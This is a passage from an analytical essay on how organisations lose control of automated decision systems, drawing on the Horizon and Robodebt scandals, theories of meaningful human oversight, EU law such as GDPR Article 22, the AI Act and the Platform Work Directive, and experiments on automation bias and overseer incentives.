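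Officials had evidence against the scheme before it began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging was not consistent with legislation. A royal commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone told Human Services about the advice at the time, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Also in 2014, an assistant director in the branch that developed the scheme worried about the lack of testing. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, adds that other public servants felt silenced when they voiced concerns, and that some left.

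The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging.

Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, could win. The tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging from 2016, and in March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. The royal commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had objected to averaging, according to a minister in an interview that the Department of Social Services published as *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

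The department didn't appeal against Carney's decisions, but it didn't follow them either, so each ruling could help the person who had brought the case without affecting the next person who received a letter. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the scheme, and decided in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

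Human Services responded to criticism in January 2017 by pausing the scheme and improving recipients' experience of it, but it kept the averaging. The government abandoned the practice only in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, when the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of it did not comply with the law. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

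In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the Queensland law magazine QLS Proctor reported. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of them, the officials who had misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four of corruption but agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

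### What a learning system would add

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt learned from data. Horizon kept accounts, and a person could have reproduced Robodebt's central calculation by hand. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". An organisation can therefore fail to question software that people are able to understand, so publishing a formula may not be enough.

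A learning system can make the problem worse by producing evidence in its own favour. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, investigates the 1,000 with the highest fraud scores and finds 50 frauds. It can truthfully report that every fraud it found had a high score, but it investigated none of the other 9,000 claims. If the vendor trains the next version on these results and counts uninvestigated claims as honest, the software will learn to give high scores to the same kinds of claims. The insurer could discover the mistake by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims, but it would have to be willing to pay to investigate claims that its system had marked as safe.

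Horizon and Robodebt are cruder examples of this. Some postmasters used their own savings to cover false shortfalls, which balanced the accounts and hid the error. Robodebt demanded money from recipients who failed to disprove a debt. Its records did not distinguish people who owed the money from people who had lost their payslips or were too frightened to argue.

### Losing the skill to judge

An organisation could still test a system against its staff's judgement if the staff keep the necessary skill. The best-known recent evidence that AI can erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced software to point out possible growths. It compares examinations that doctors carried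 out without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they carried out without it in the three months after.

Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter.

The study was observational, however, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres' total number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas but become less watchful after getting used to software that pointed them out. That would still be bad for patients, though it might be easier to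 reverse, and the study did not follow the doctors for long enough to find out.

An organisation can lose a skill when the staff who have it leave, even if none of them forget it. Once the handlers who can rank claims by eye have retired, the insurer has no second ranking to compare with the software's. Not every lost skill matters in this way. Few people regret that accountants no longer add up long columns by hand, because accountants can check a total by other means. The insurer needs to keep whatever skill it would need to notice that the fraud score had gone wrong.

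### When the supplier knows more than the client

The insurer might not need this skill if it could rely on the vendor to report mistakes, but the Post Office's experience with Fujitsu gives reason to doubt that it can. David McDonnell, a former Fujitsu development manager, told the inquiry that unqualified staff had worked on part of Horizon and followed poor practices. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness troubled by his findings* says he had helped to write an internal report on its development. So at least some people at the supplier had looked closely at the software and found problems with it.

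A supplier has a commercial reason not to share such findings, particularly when its client relies on the product in court. The client may also prefer not to ask. If the insurer learned that the score had delayed payment to thousands of honest customers, it would have to compensate them. As long as it knows only what is in the vendor's monthly report, it can carry on in good conscience.

An organisation finds it difficult to give up software once its daily work depends on it. In July 2025, almost six years after the judgment against the Post Office, all its branches still used a version of Horizon. The inquiry's chair had initially assumed that this version was much more robust than earlier ones, but wrote that, given evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters, the assumption might no longer be wholly justified. By then the Post Office could hardly deny that Horizon had produced false data, but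 it still needed some system to open its branches.

### From doing the work to checking it

Organisations can become dependent in a different way when software produces more than people can check. This has happened very quickly in software development. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that its language model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

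Suppose in 2024 a colleague needed half an hour to review what one engineer contributed in a day. At 45 times the volume, reviewing it with the same care would take more than 22 hours. People must therefore read selectively, find quicker ways to check or leave part of the checking to software. Any of these may be reasonable, but the organisation then depends on how the code that people read is chosen.

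People are also letting AI direct some of their work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

Scientists report a similar pressure on checking. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. A longer backlog is not in itself a loss of control, since a scientist who knows that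 an idea is untested is better placed than a manager who thinks somebody else has checked it.

Robodebt illustrates the second situation, although it did not involve AI. The ministers who approved the scheme met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and it was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. They relied on summaries and a checklist meant to show whether a proposal needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that government could not have functioned otherwise. An appeals manager later told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, and although most of the 400 presumably had other work, one of them could have read Carney's five decisions.

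Reviewing also tends to encourage single-loop learning. A person with fifty items to approve before lunch will compare each with the existing criteria and is unlikely to ask whether the criteria are right. People who no longer have to write every line of code or process every simple claim could use the time they save to ask that, if their employer lets them. But if the insurer uses faster software to give each handler twice as many claims, the handlers will have no more time to question the criteria than before.

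### What the systems made easier to ignore

An obvious objection is that Horizon and Robodebt were failures of management. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's explanation of how the first official it examined came to mislead his colleagues supports this view, because none of the causes it lists is a property of software. They are the compliance branch's profound ignorance of social security law, its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from a senior manager. In a statement by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, likewise attributed the Horizon scandal to choices that many people made over two decades, and admitted that the organisation had not listened to postmasters.

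This is right about who is to blame. People brought the prosecutions and misled the Ombudsman, and blaming the software would give them a convenient excuse. The defensive behaviour that Argyris and Schön described would probably also have appeared in an office that used paper ledgers.

But some systems make it easier than others for managers to avoid an awkward fact. To establish that the café worker owed a debt, the department needed to know what she had earned in a particular fortnight. An official investigating by hand would have had to leave that figure blank until an employer or a bank statement supplied it. Robodebt's averaging filled in $1,000, so the department could send a letter without anybody noticing that it didn't know her actual earnings. It also left the recipient to do the investigating, so each additional accusation took the department little work.

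Horizon made it easier to ignore the difference between what was recorded and what had happened. The Post Office and a postmaster could at least have gone through the entries in a paper ledger together and argued about them. Horizon instead gave the Post Office a total that no particular person seemed to have produced, and a postmaster who disputed it seemed to be disputing arithmetic. Many postmasters also recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem, which they couldn't easily disprove from their own branches.

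The same technology could have helped the Post Office to find the fault. A central system can count unexplained shortfalls across thousands of branches, and a sudden rise in apparent theft among people with good records might have led somebody to ask what had changed in 1999. Whether a system hides or exposes its faults therefore depends partly on how managers use it. This is a better reply to the critics than saying that technology made no difference, because managers remain responsible for choosing and continuing to trust a system that made the wrong question easier to ask.

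### Whether organisations become unable to question

Premise 4 is too strong as originally stated. People questioned Horizon and Robodebt almost continuously, including some who worked for the organisations. The Post Office and the Australian departments were able to question their systems in the sense that they had, or could have obtained, the necessary information. But their complaints procedures, lawyers and managers did not change the organisations' assumptions in response, so courts or outside lawyers had to.

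The cases also differ in how much each organisation depended on its system. The Post Office could not run its branches without Horizon or a replacement. Australia stopped using averaged income as sole proof of a debt within a few months of the Solicitor-General's advice, and went on paying benefits. The government had counted on the money Robodebt would recover, but expected savings are easier to give up than a system that every branch uses all day. Robodebt is therefore good evidence that an organisation can refuse to learn, but not that dependence causes the refusal.

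Two scandals also cannot show how often this happens. Inquiries investigate disasters, so they miss cases where a company corrects its software after staff complain. There may also be organisations whose systems have been wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. The premise is defensible as a claim about risk: when an organisation's records, skills and technical knowledge all depend on one system, evidence against that system becomes harder to produce and easier to dismiss, and correction is more likely to have to come from outside.

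Outsiders are most likely to intervene when the harm is severe. Postmasters who had lost their homes and reputations had reason to spend years fighting the Post Office. But a customer who waits three extra weeks for the money to repair her ceiling will probably complain once and change insurers. The insurer will record only that a customer with a high fraud score has left.

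## When human oversight counts as control

A human decision at the end of a process is not enough for control, since people decided to bring the Horizon prosecutions. Legislators often require that a person watch a system and be allowed to step in, because this seems a natural remedy for software that nobody questions. An insurer can likewise reassure its customers by promising that a person signs every refusal. Philosophers and judges have tried to work out what that person must know and be able to do before her oversight counts as control, and their answers overlap a good deal.

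### Reasons and responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded that people, not computers, stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. Many governments agreed before anyone had worked out what this involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and they meant these to cover civilian systems too.

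Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a thing only if she would not believe it if it were false. To test a system, we therefore ask what it would do if the facts were different. In one of their examples, a program correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have misidentified a husky photographed in snow.

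The fraud score for the leaking ceiling claim has the same fault. The insurer's contractor caused all three leaks, but the score is 84, just as it would be if the customer had invented them. The insurer bought the score to catch dishonest people, but it is unaffected by the one fact that shows this customer is honest.

Control in this sense does not guarantee decent treatment. If the insurer secretly wanted to wear down everyone who claims often, the score would serve that purpose well, and the people who chose it would control a disgraceful practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They also leave open whose reasons count, so two people who agree on how the software works may still disagree about whether it is under human control.

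The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. She need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash she could no longer avoid, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition. Something similar could easily happen with the claims software. The vendor's engineer may know that earlier claims push up the score but regard refusals as the insurer's business, while the claims manager may expect to answer for refusals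 but think that a score of 84 is strong evidence of fraud.

Neither condition requires a person to look at every case. People can exercise control in advance, for instance by setting aside a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The insurer could likewise decide not to use the score for any claim that involves its own contractor's work.

### Two minutes per claim

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a particular person's oversight works. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that the person must meet four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and her options. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on a course of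 action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, which here means wanting to prevent harm while giving other interests their due. Anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so they sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Suppose software agents now prepare the insurer's refusals and the handlers approve them, spending about two minutes on each. A handler then approves about 210 refusals in seven working hours.

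An overseer who has a button that stops a refusal letter appears to have causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer. Her button would be a pseudo-option if the stopped claim went back to the same agents and returned an hour later as the same refusal. On their account, an unattractive option is still real. If stopping letters costs her part of her bonus, she keeps her causal power, but the bonus threatens her intentions.

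Epistemic access is the bigger difficulty. In two minutes she can read the agents' summary but not the three old files, which take half an hour. She does not need perfect knowledge, and two minutes would be enough if the summary included the fact that the insurer's contractor had repaired the same joint twice. If it includes only the number of claims, three in two years, she has no reason to look further.

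More time would help. If one refusal in twenty needs half an hour and the rest need two minutes, the average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 minutes, so the insurer would need 70% more reviewing time than if it spent two minutes on every refusal. An insurer that refuses to pay for this has in effect decided that customers whose refusals need half an hour will not get a proper review.

Drunkenness and sleepwalking can deprive a person of self-control, and Sterz and colleagues add work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. By her hundred-and-fiftieth refusal, even a conscientious handler may no longer be able to concentrate. Her intentions may also suffer if the insurer asks her both to protect customers and to process refusals quickly. Requiring a written justification for each override could make her more careful, or it could discourage her from overriding.

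Her review might therefore be adequate for a claim about a stolen bicycle but useless for one about the leaking ceiling. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. That is sensible as philosophy but awkward for anyone enforcing a rule, because the insurer will say its reviewers are effective enough.

If the handler could not have known about the pipe joint, she also does not meet the conditions for moral responsibility, even though her name is on the letter. People in her position seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than overseers who had a choice. Feeling responsible differs from being responsible, but an organisation that relies on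 signatures may end up with reviewers who rightly believe that someone else is responsible for the result.

### When a decision counts as automated

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve", but courts have narrowed this apparent loophole in two ways.

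SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other clients. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that when a lender draws so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

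The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The invented insurer and its vendor divide their knowledge in the same way. If handlers sent nearly every claim above 80 for investigation, a court could treat the score of 84 as the decision, even though handlers could override it. The customer would still have to show that waiting weeks for the repair money affects her seriously enough, and she might not be able to.

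This test is whether people really make the decisions, however good those decisions are. Even if handlers nearly always followed a score because it was nearly always right, the law would still treat the decisions as automated. That seems reasonable to me, because a customer needs an explanation for a mistake just as much when the system is usually accurate.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to permanently close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and Uber argued that two members of its risk team then examined each case under internal rules that required them to look at other facts as well. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point and found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic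 act".

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three drivers won under Article 22 because Uber failed to explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. The judges did not decide that two reviewers were too few or that they worked too fast. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures of drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

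An interview is imperfect evidence of control, because the interviewer may have no power to change anything. But it does give the driver a chance to mention a fact that the software lacks, a chance the customer with the leaking ceiling never got. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes that the judges also refused to let Uber use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions.

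Most decisions that software makes about workers are less serious than dismissal, and a new Dutch case may show whether Article 22 covers them. In Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summons in a collective action against Uber, the foundation alleges that the company unlawfully automates decisions about which rides drivers are offered and what they earn from them. It also alleges that Uber had no right to train its algorithms on the drivers' personal data. These are one side's claims, but if they succeed, employers could no longer assume that many small automated decisions matter less than a single large one.

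### What the AI Act asks of providers and employers

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make human oversight of "high-risk" systems possible beforehand, rather than testing afterwards whether a person was really involved. The duties fall partly on the provider that develops a system and partly on the deployer that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary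 competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these provisions. Understanding and interpretation are forms of epistemic access, while reversing an output or stopping the system takes causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law deals with what people do rather than why they do it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list mentions a system's output but not its input. The handler might interpret a score of 84 exactly as the system's designers intended and still not know that three claims for one bad repair had gone into it.

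Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer with 210 refusals a day lacks "the necessary support", but an employer could answer that the Act leaves it free to organise its own resources. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism of how the Act divides responsibilities. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. If the vendor of the claims software put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, it would do little to help a handler whose employer pays her by the minute.

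The Act's coverage is also uneven. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, but in insurance it includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The screen that ranks the claims handlers could therefore count as high-risk, while the fraud score, which determines how long a customer with water damage waits on a claim, probably would not.

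These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, employees and customers have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

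Couriers and drivers have better formal rights than the claims handlers do. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive has separate rules for oversight, decisions and review.

A platform must have enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority. This protection comes closer to the condition of fitting intentions than anything in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, since an overseer who fears for her job has a strong reason to approve everything. The platform must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate, at least every two years, how its systems' decisions affect the people who work through it. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps, which may include changing the system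 or no longer using it.

Only a human may restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account or end the contract, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as a ban on firing by algorithm. For other significant decisions, a worker can ask for an explanation and then for a review. The platform has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

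The duty to evaluate matters most for reflexive control. An evaluation could show that the software closes accounts for a bad reason and lead the platform to change the software, whereas a successful review reopens only one courier's account. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce a system or change it substantially, although they do not need the representatives' consent. Even so, an insurer under the same rules would have had to talk to its handlers before signing a contract that let only the vendor change the weightings.

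Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds Lithuania to those that finished in time. It reports that about ten more had completed consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive.

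The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that fail to do so to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for a delay over another directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked it to. The delay affects many of the estimated 43 million people who do platform work in the EU.

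The Directive also presumes an employment relationship where the facts show "direction and control", and the platform has to disprove it (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Software that assigns and evaluates work can be part of the evidence, so a platform that manages its couriers closely through an app will find it harder to argue that they are independent.

Ordinary employees may eventually get comparable rules. The Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2026 that would cover algorithmic management, among other subjects. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act cannot help the claims team soon. Outside the EU, the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. The convention will bind only the countries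 that ratify it.

### The Maven strikes

Even when a person takes the final decision, it can be doubtful whether anyone was in control. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

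Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A rate of a thousand targets a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, because many people can work at once. The rate averages one target every 86 seconds, which is shorter than the handlers' two minutes, but if twenty teams had shared the targets equally, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. Speed on this scale is a reason to ask how the targets were checked, but it doesn't by itself prove that the checking failed.

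The tracking condition is more useful here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with a military method for finding out whether children are present at a target. The method must lead to the belief that children are present if they are, and absent if they are not. If the intelligence about Minab was as outdated as the reports suggest, the targeting procedure probably failed this test. Palantir's denial could still be true, because software can process outdated information exactly as its makers intended. The condition applies to the whole procedure, including the people who supply the data and those who rely on it.

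The other reported failures would point to different conditions. If somebody warned that the target was a school and nobody acted, the person with epistemic access lacked causal power, or those with the power did not pay attention. If officers trusted the system too much, they did not understand its limits and may not have met the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted years ago that commanders could meet this condition with autonomous weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including the possible presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off at once and how well its operators were trained. A commander may be unable to consider all this even when a procedure requires it.

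Maven is not an autonomous weapon if people choose what to strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say which condition failed, if any did. The statement "a human makes the final decision" could be true whether the procedure was careful or hopeless. Even if people lost control, responsibility could still trace back to whoever should have updated the intelligence or trained the officers, as with the drunk driver. The EU's AI Act would not help in a case like this because it exempts military systems.

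### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or call for human discretion. He bases his criticism on evidence that people often cannot do what such policies expect of them. If an agency may use a faulty algorithm as long as somebody oversees it, and the overseer cannot catch the faults, then the rule has made the algorithm acceptable without making it safer. The agency can point to the overseer when critics object, and blame them when something goes wrong.

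The EU's data protection supervisor takes up part of this argument in its TechDispatch *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system, and that operators have the authority to decide. It also borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a machine and so protects its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The handler who signs 210 refusals a day would be in that position.

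Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach to remedy the AI Act's reliance on individual overseers.

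Sterz and colleagues reply that human oversight should not be dismissed before working out when it is effective. In some studies, operators have caught automated systems' errors, and better design can help them do so. In one arrangement, a system offers a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds alone; otherwise, a person chooses. This has made the joint decisions more accurate in some tasks. Sterz and colleagues are nevertheless as wary as Green of laws that demand effective oversight without a clear idea of what it is.

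Their reply answers the claim that people are useless as overseers. It is weaker against the charge that oversight gives these systems legitimacy, because a company could claim to meet the four conditions as easily as it now promises a human in the loop. Green is right to ask for evidence before a system goes into use. If the insurer added forty refusals it knew to be wrong to the handlers' queue and the handlers stopped only three, it could hardly keep advertising the review as a safeguard.

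His second step is harder to transfer to an organisation such as an insurer, which has no electorate. The nearest equivalents to democratic review are probably a regulator and the consultation of workers' representatives that the Platform Work Directive requires. Approval from above can also be as much of a formality as a reviewer's signature, as it was when Australian ministers approved Robodebt.

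## What organisations can do to keep people in control

Measures have to match what people have lost, which may be control of a single decision, of their working relations, of the rules, or of the knowledge they need to judge the system. If an insurer gives its claims handlers half an hour for difficult files, this can help a customer with a leaking ceiling, but it doesn't change a contract that lets only the vendor alter the fraud score. A right to inspect that score is also little use to a handler who has nine minutes per claim. The evidence for these measures is uneven, with many experiments on single decisions but mostly case studies on changing the rules.

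### Single decisions

Some decisions should stay with people however accurate the software is. These include decisions that can cause irreversible harm. If the insurer wrongly delays a payment, it can pay later with interest, but if it refuses a customer emergency accommodation and her ceiling collapses on her, it cannot undo the injury. Decisions that depend on disputed values should also stay with people. For example, more data about past claims will not settle whether an insurer may hold earlier misfortunes against a customer. The case for reserving these decisions is based more on argument than on measurement. The list has to be short, because people who must approve every decision will have little time to examine each one.

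When people do decide, small differences in effort affect what they choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to annotate material. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The claims software has this fault, since overriding a proposal takes more work than accepting it.

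Even a handler who knows exactly how reliable the software is may accept its advice when her own judgement would be more accurate, because working the case out herself takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model. The handler gains *r* for a correct decision, loses *l* for a wrong one, and spends effort worth *c* if she works the case out herself. The software is right with probability *a*, and she would be right with probability *h*. On average, she does at least as well for herself by accepting its advice whenever *a* ≥ *h* − *c*/(*r* + *l*).

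Suppose the handler gains £3 from a correct decision, loses £3 from a wrong one, and reading the files takes effort she values at 60p. She would be right 90% of the time if she read them, and the software is right 82% of the time. Accepting the software's advice is better for her whenever its accuracy is above 0.90 − 0.60/6 = 0.80, so she accepts it even though her own judgement is more accurate.

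Holstein and colleagues then tested whether pay could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion for each. One group earned 6p per correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The last group earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

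| Pay scheme | Suggestions accepted outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Many people who could earn a bonus on every image gamed it by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people tend to beat the AI. But it also increased mental load and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed suggests that people offered it gave about 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The targeted bonus therefore makes sense for an employer only if wrong answers do serious harm.

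Paying people for accuracy does not always help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for correct ratings did not make raters more accurate overall, with or without AI assistance. Laboratory studies may exaggerate how carelessly people treat advice at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs.

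In Holstein and colleagues' model, the distortion disappears if the person loses nothing by making an effort. The insurer could get close to this by stopping the clock while a handler reads old files, which would be simpler than designing a bonus. Claims would take longer, however, and handlers would occasionally use the untimed periods for long breaks.

The insurer also needs a policy for overrides that turn out badly, especially as managers may cut people's bonuses for departing from advice even when those people were right to do so. It should judge an override by the reasons the handler had at the time. If she paid for the ceiling because the file showed three failed repairs, her reason was good even if the customer turns out to have lied about a carpet.

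Reviewing only the cases where handlers override the software would give them another reason to agree with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also reviewing cases where they agree. It further recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding does not harm their careers where the employer measures throughput. These are design principles rather than experimental results, but they address a real gap, because a mistake that a handler accepts otherwise looks like routine work.

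Organisations can let new staff overrule AI systems from the start instead of waiting until they have learned the job. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* describes an experiment that suggests this is the better approach. Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong gave 161 participants online tasks that simulated decisions with AI. Those who could overrule the system early on were more motivated and learned more about the task. Combining this freedom with incentive pay worked particularly well, while delaying it reduced motivation.

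The university's announcement includes no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how many mistakes would be worth tolerating while people learn. Those mistakes hurt nobody in an experiment, but at the insurer a customer would bear the consequences. New handlers could start by overriding proposals on small claims, with an experienced colleague reading their reasons the same day.

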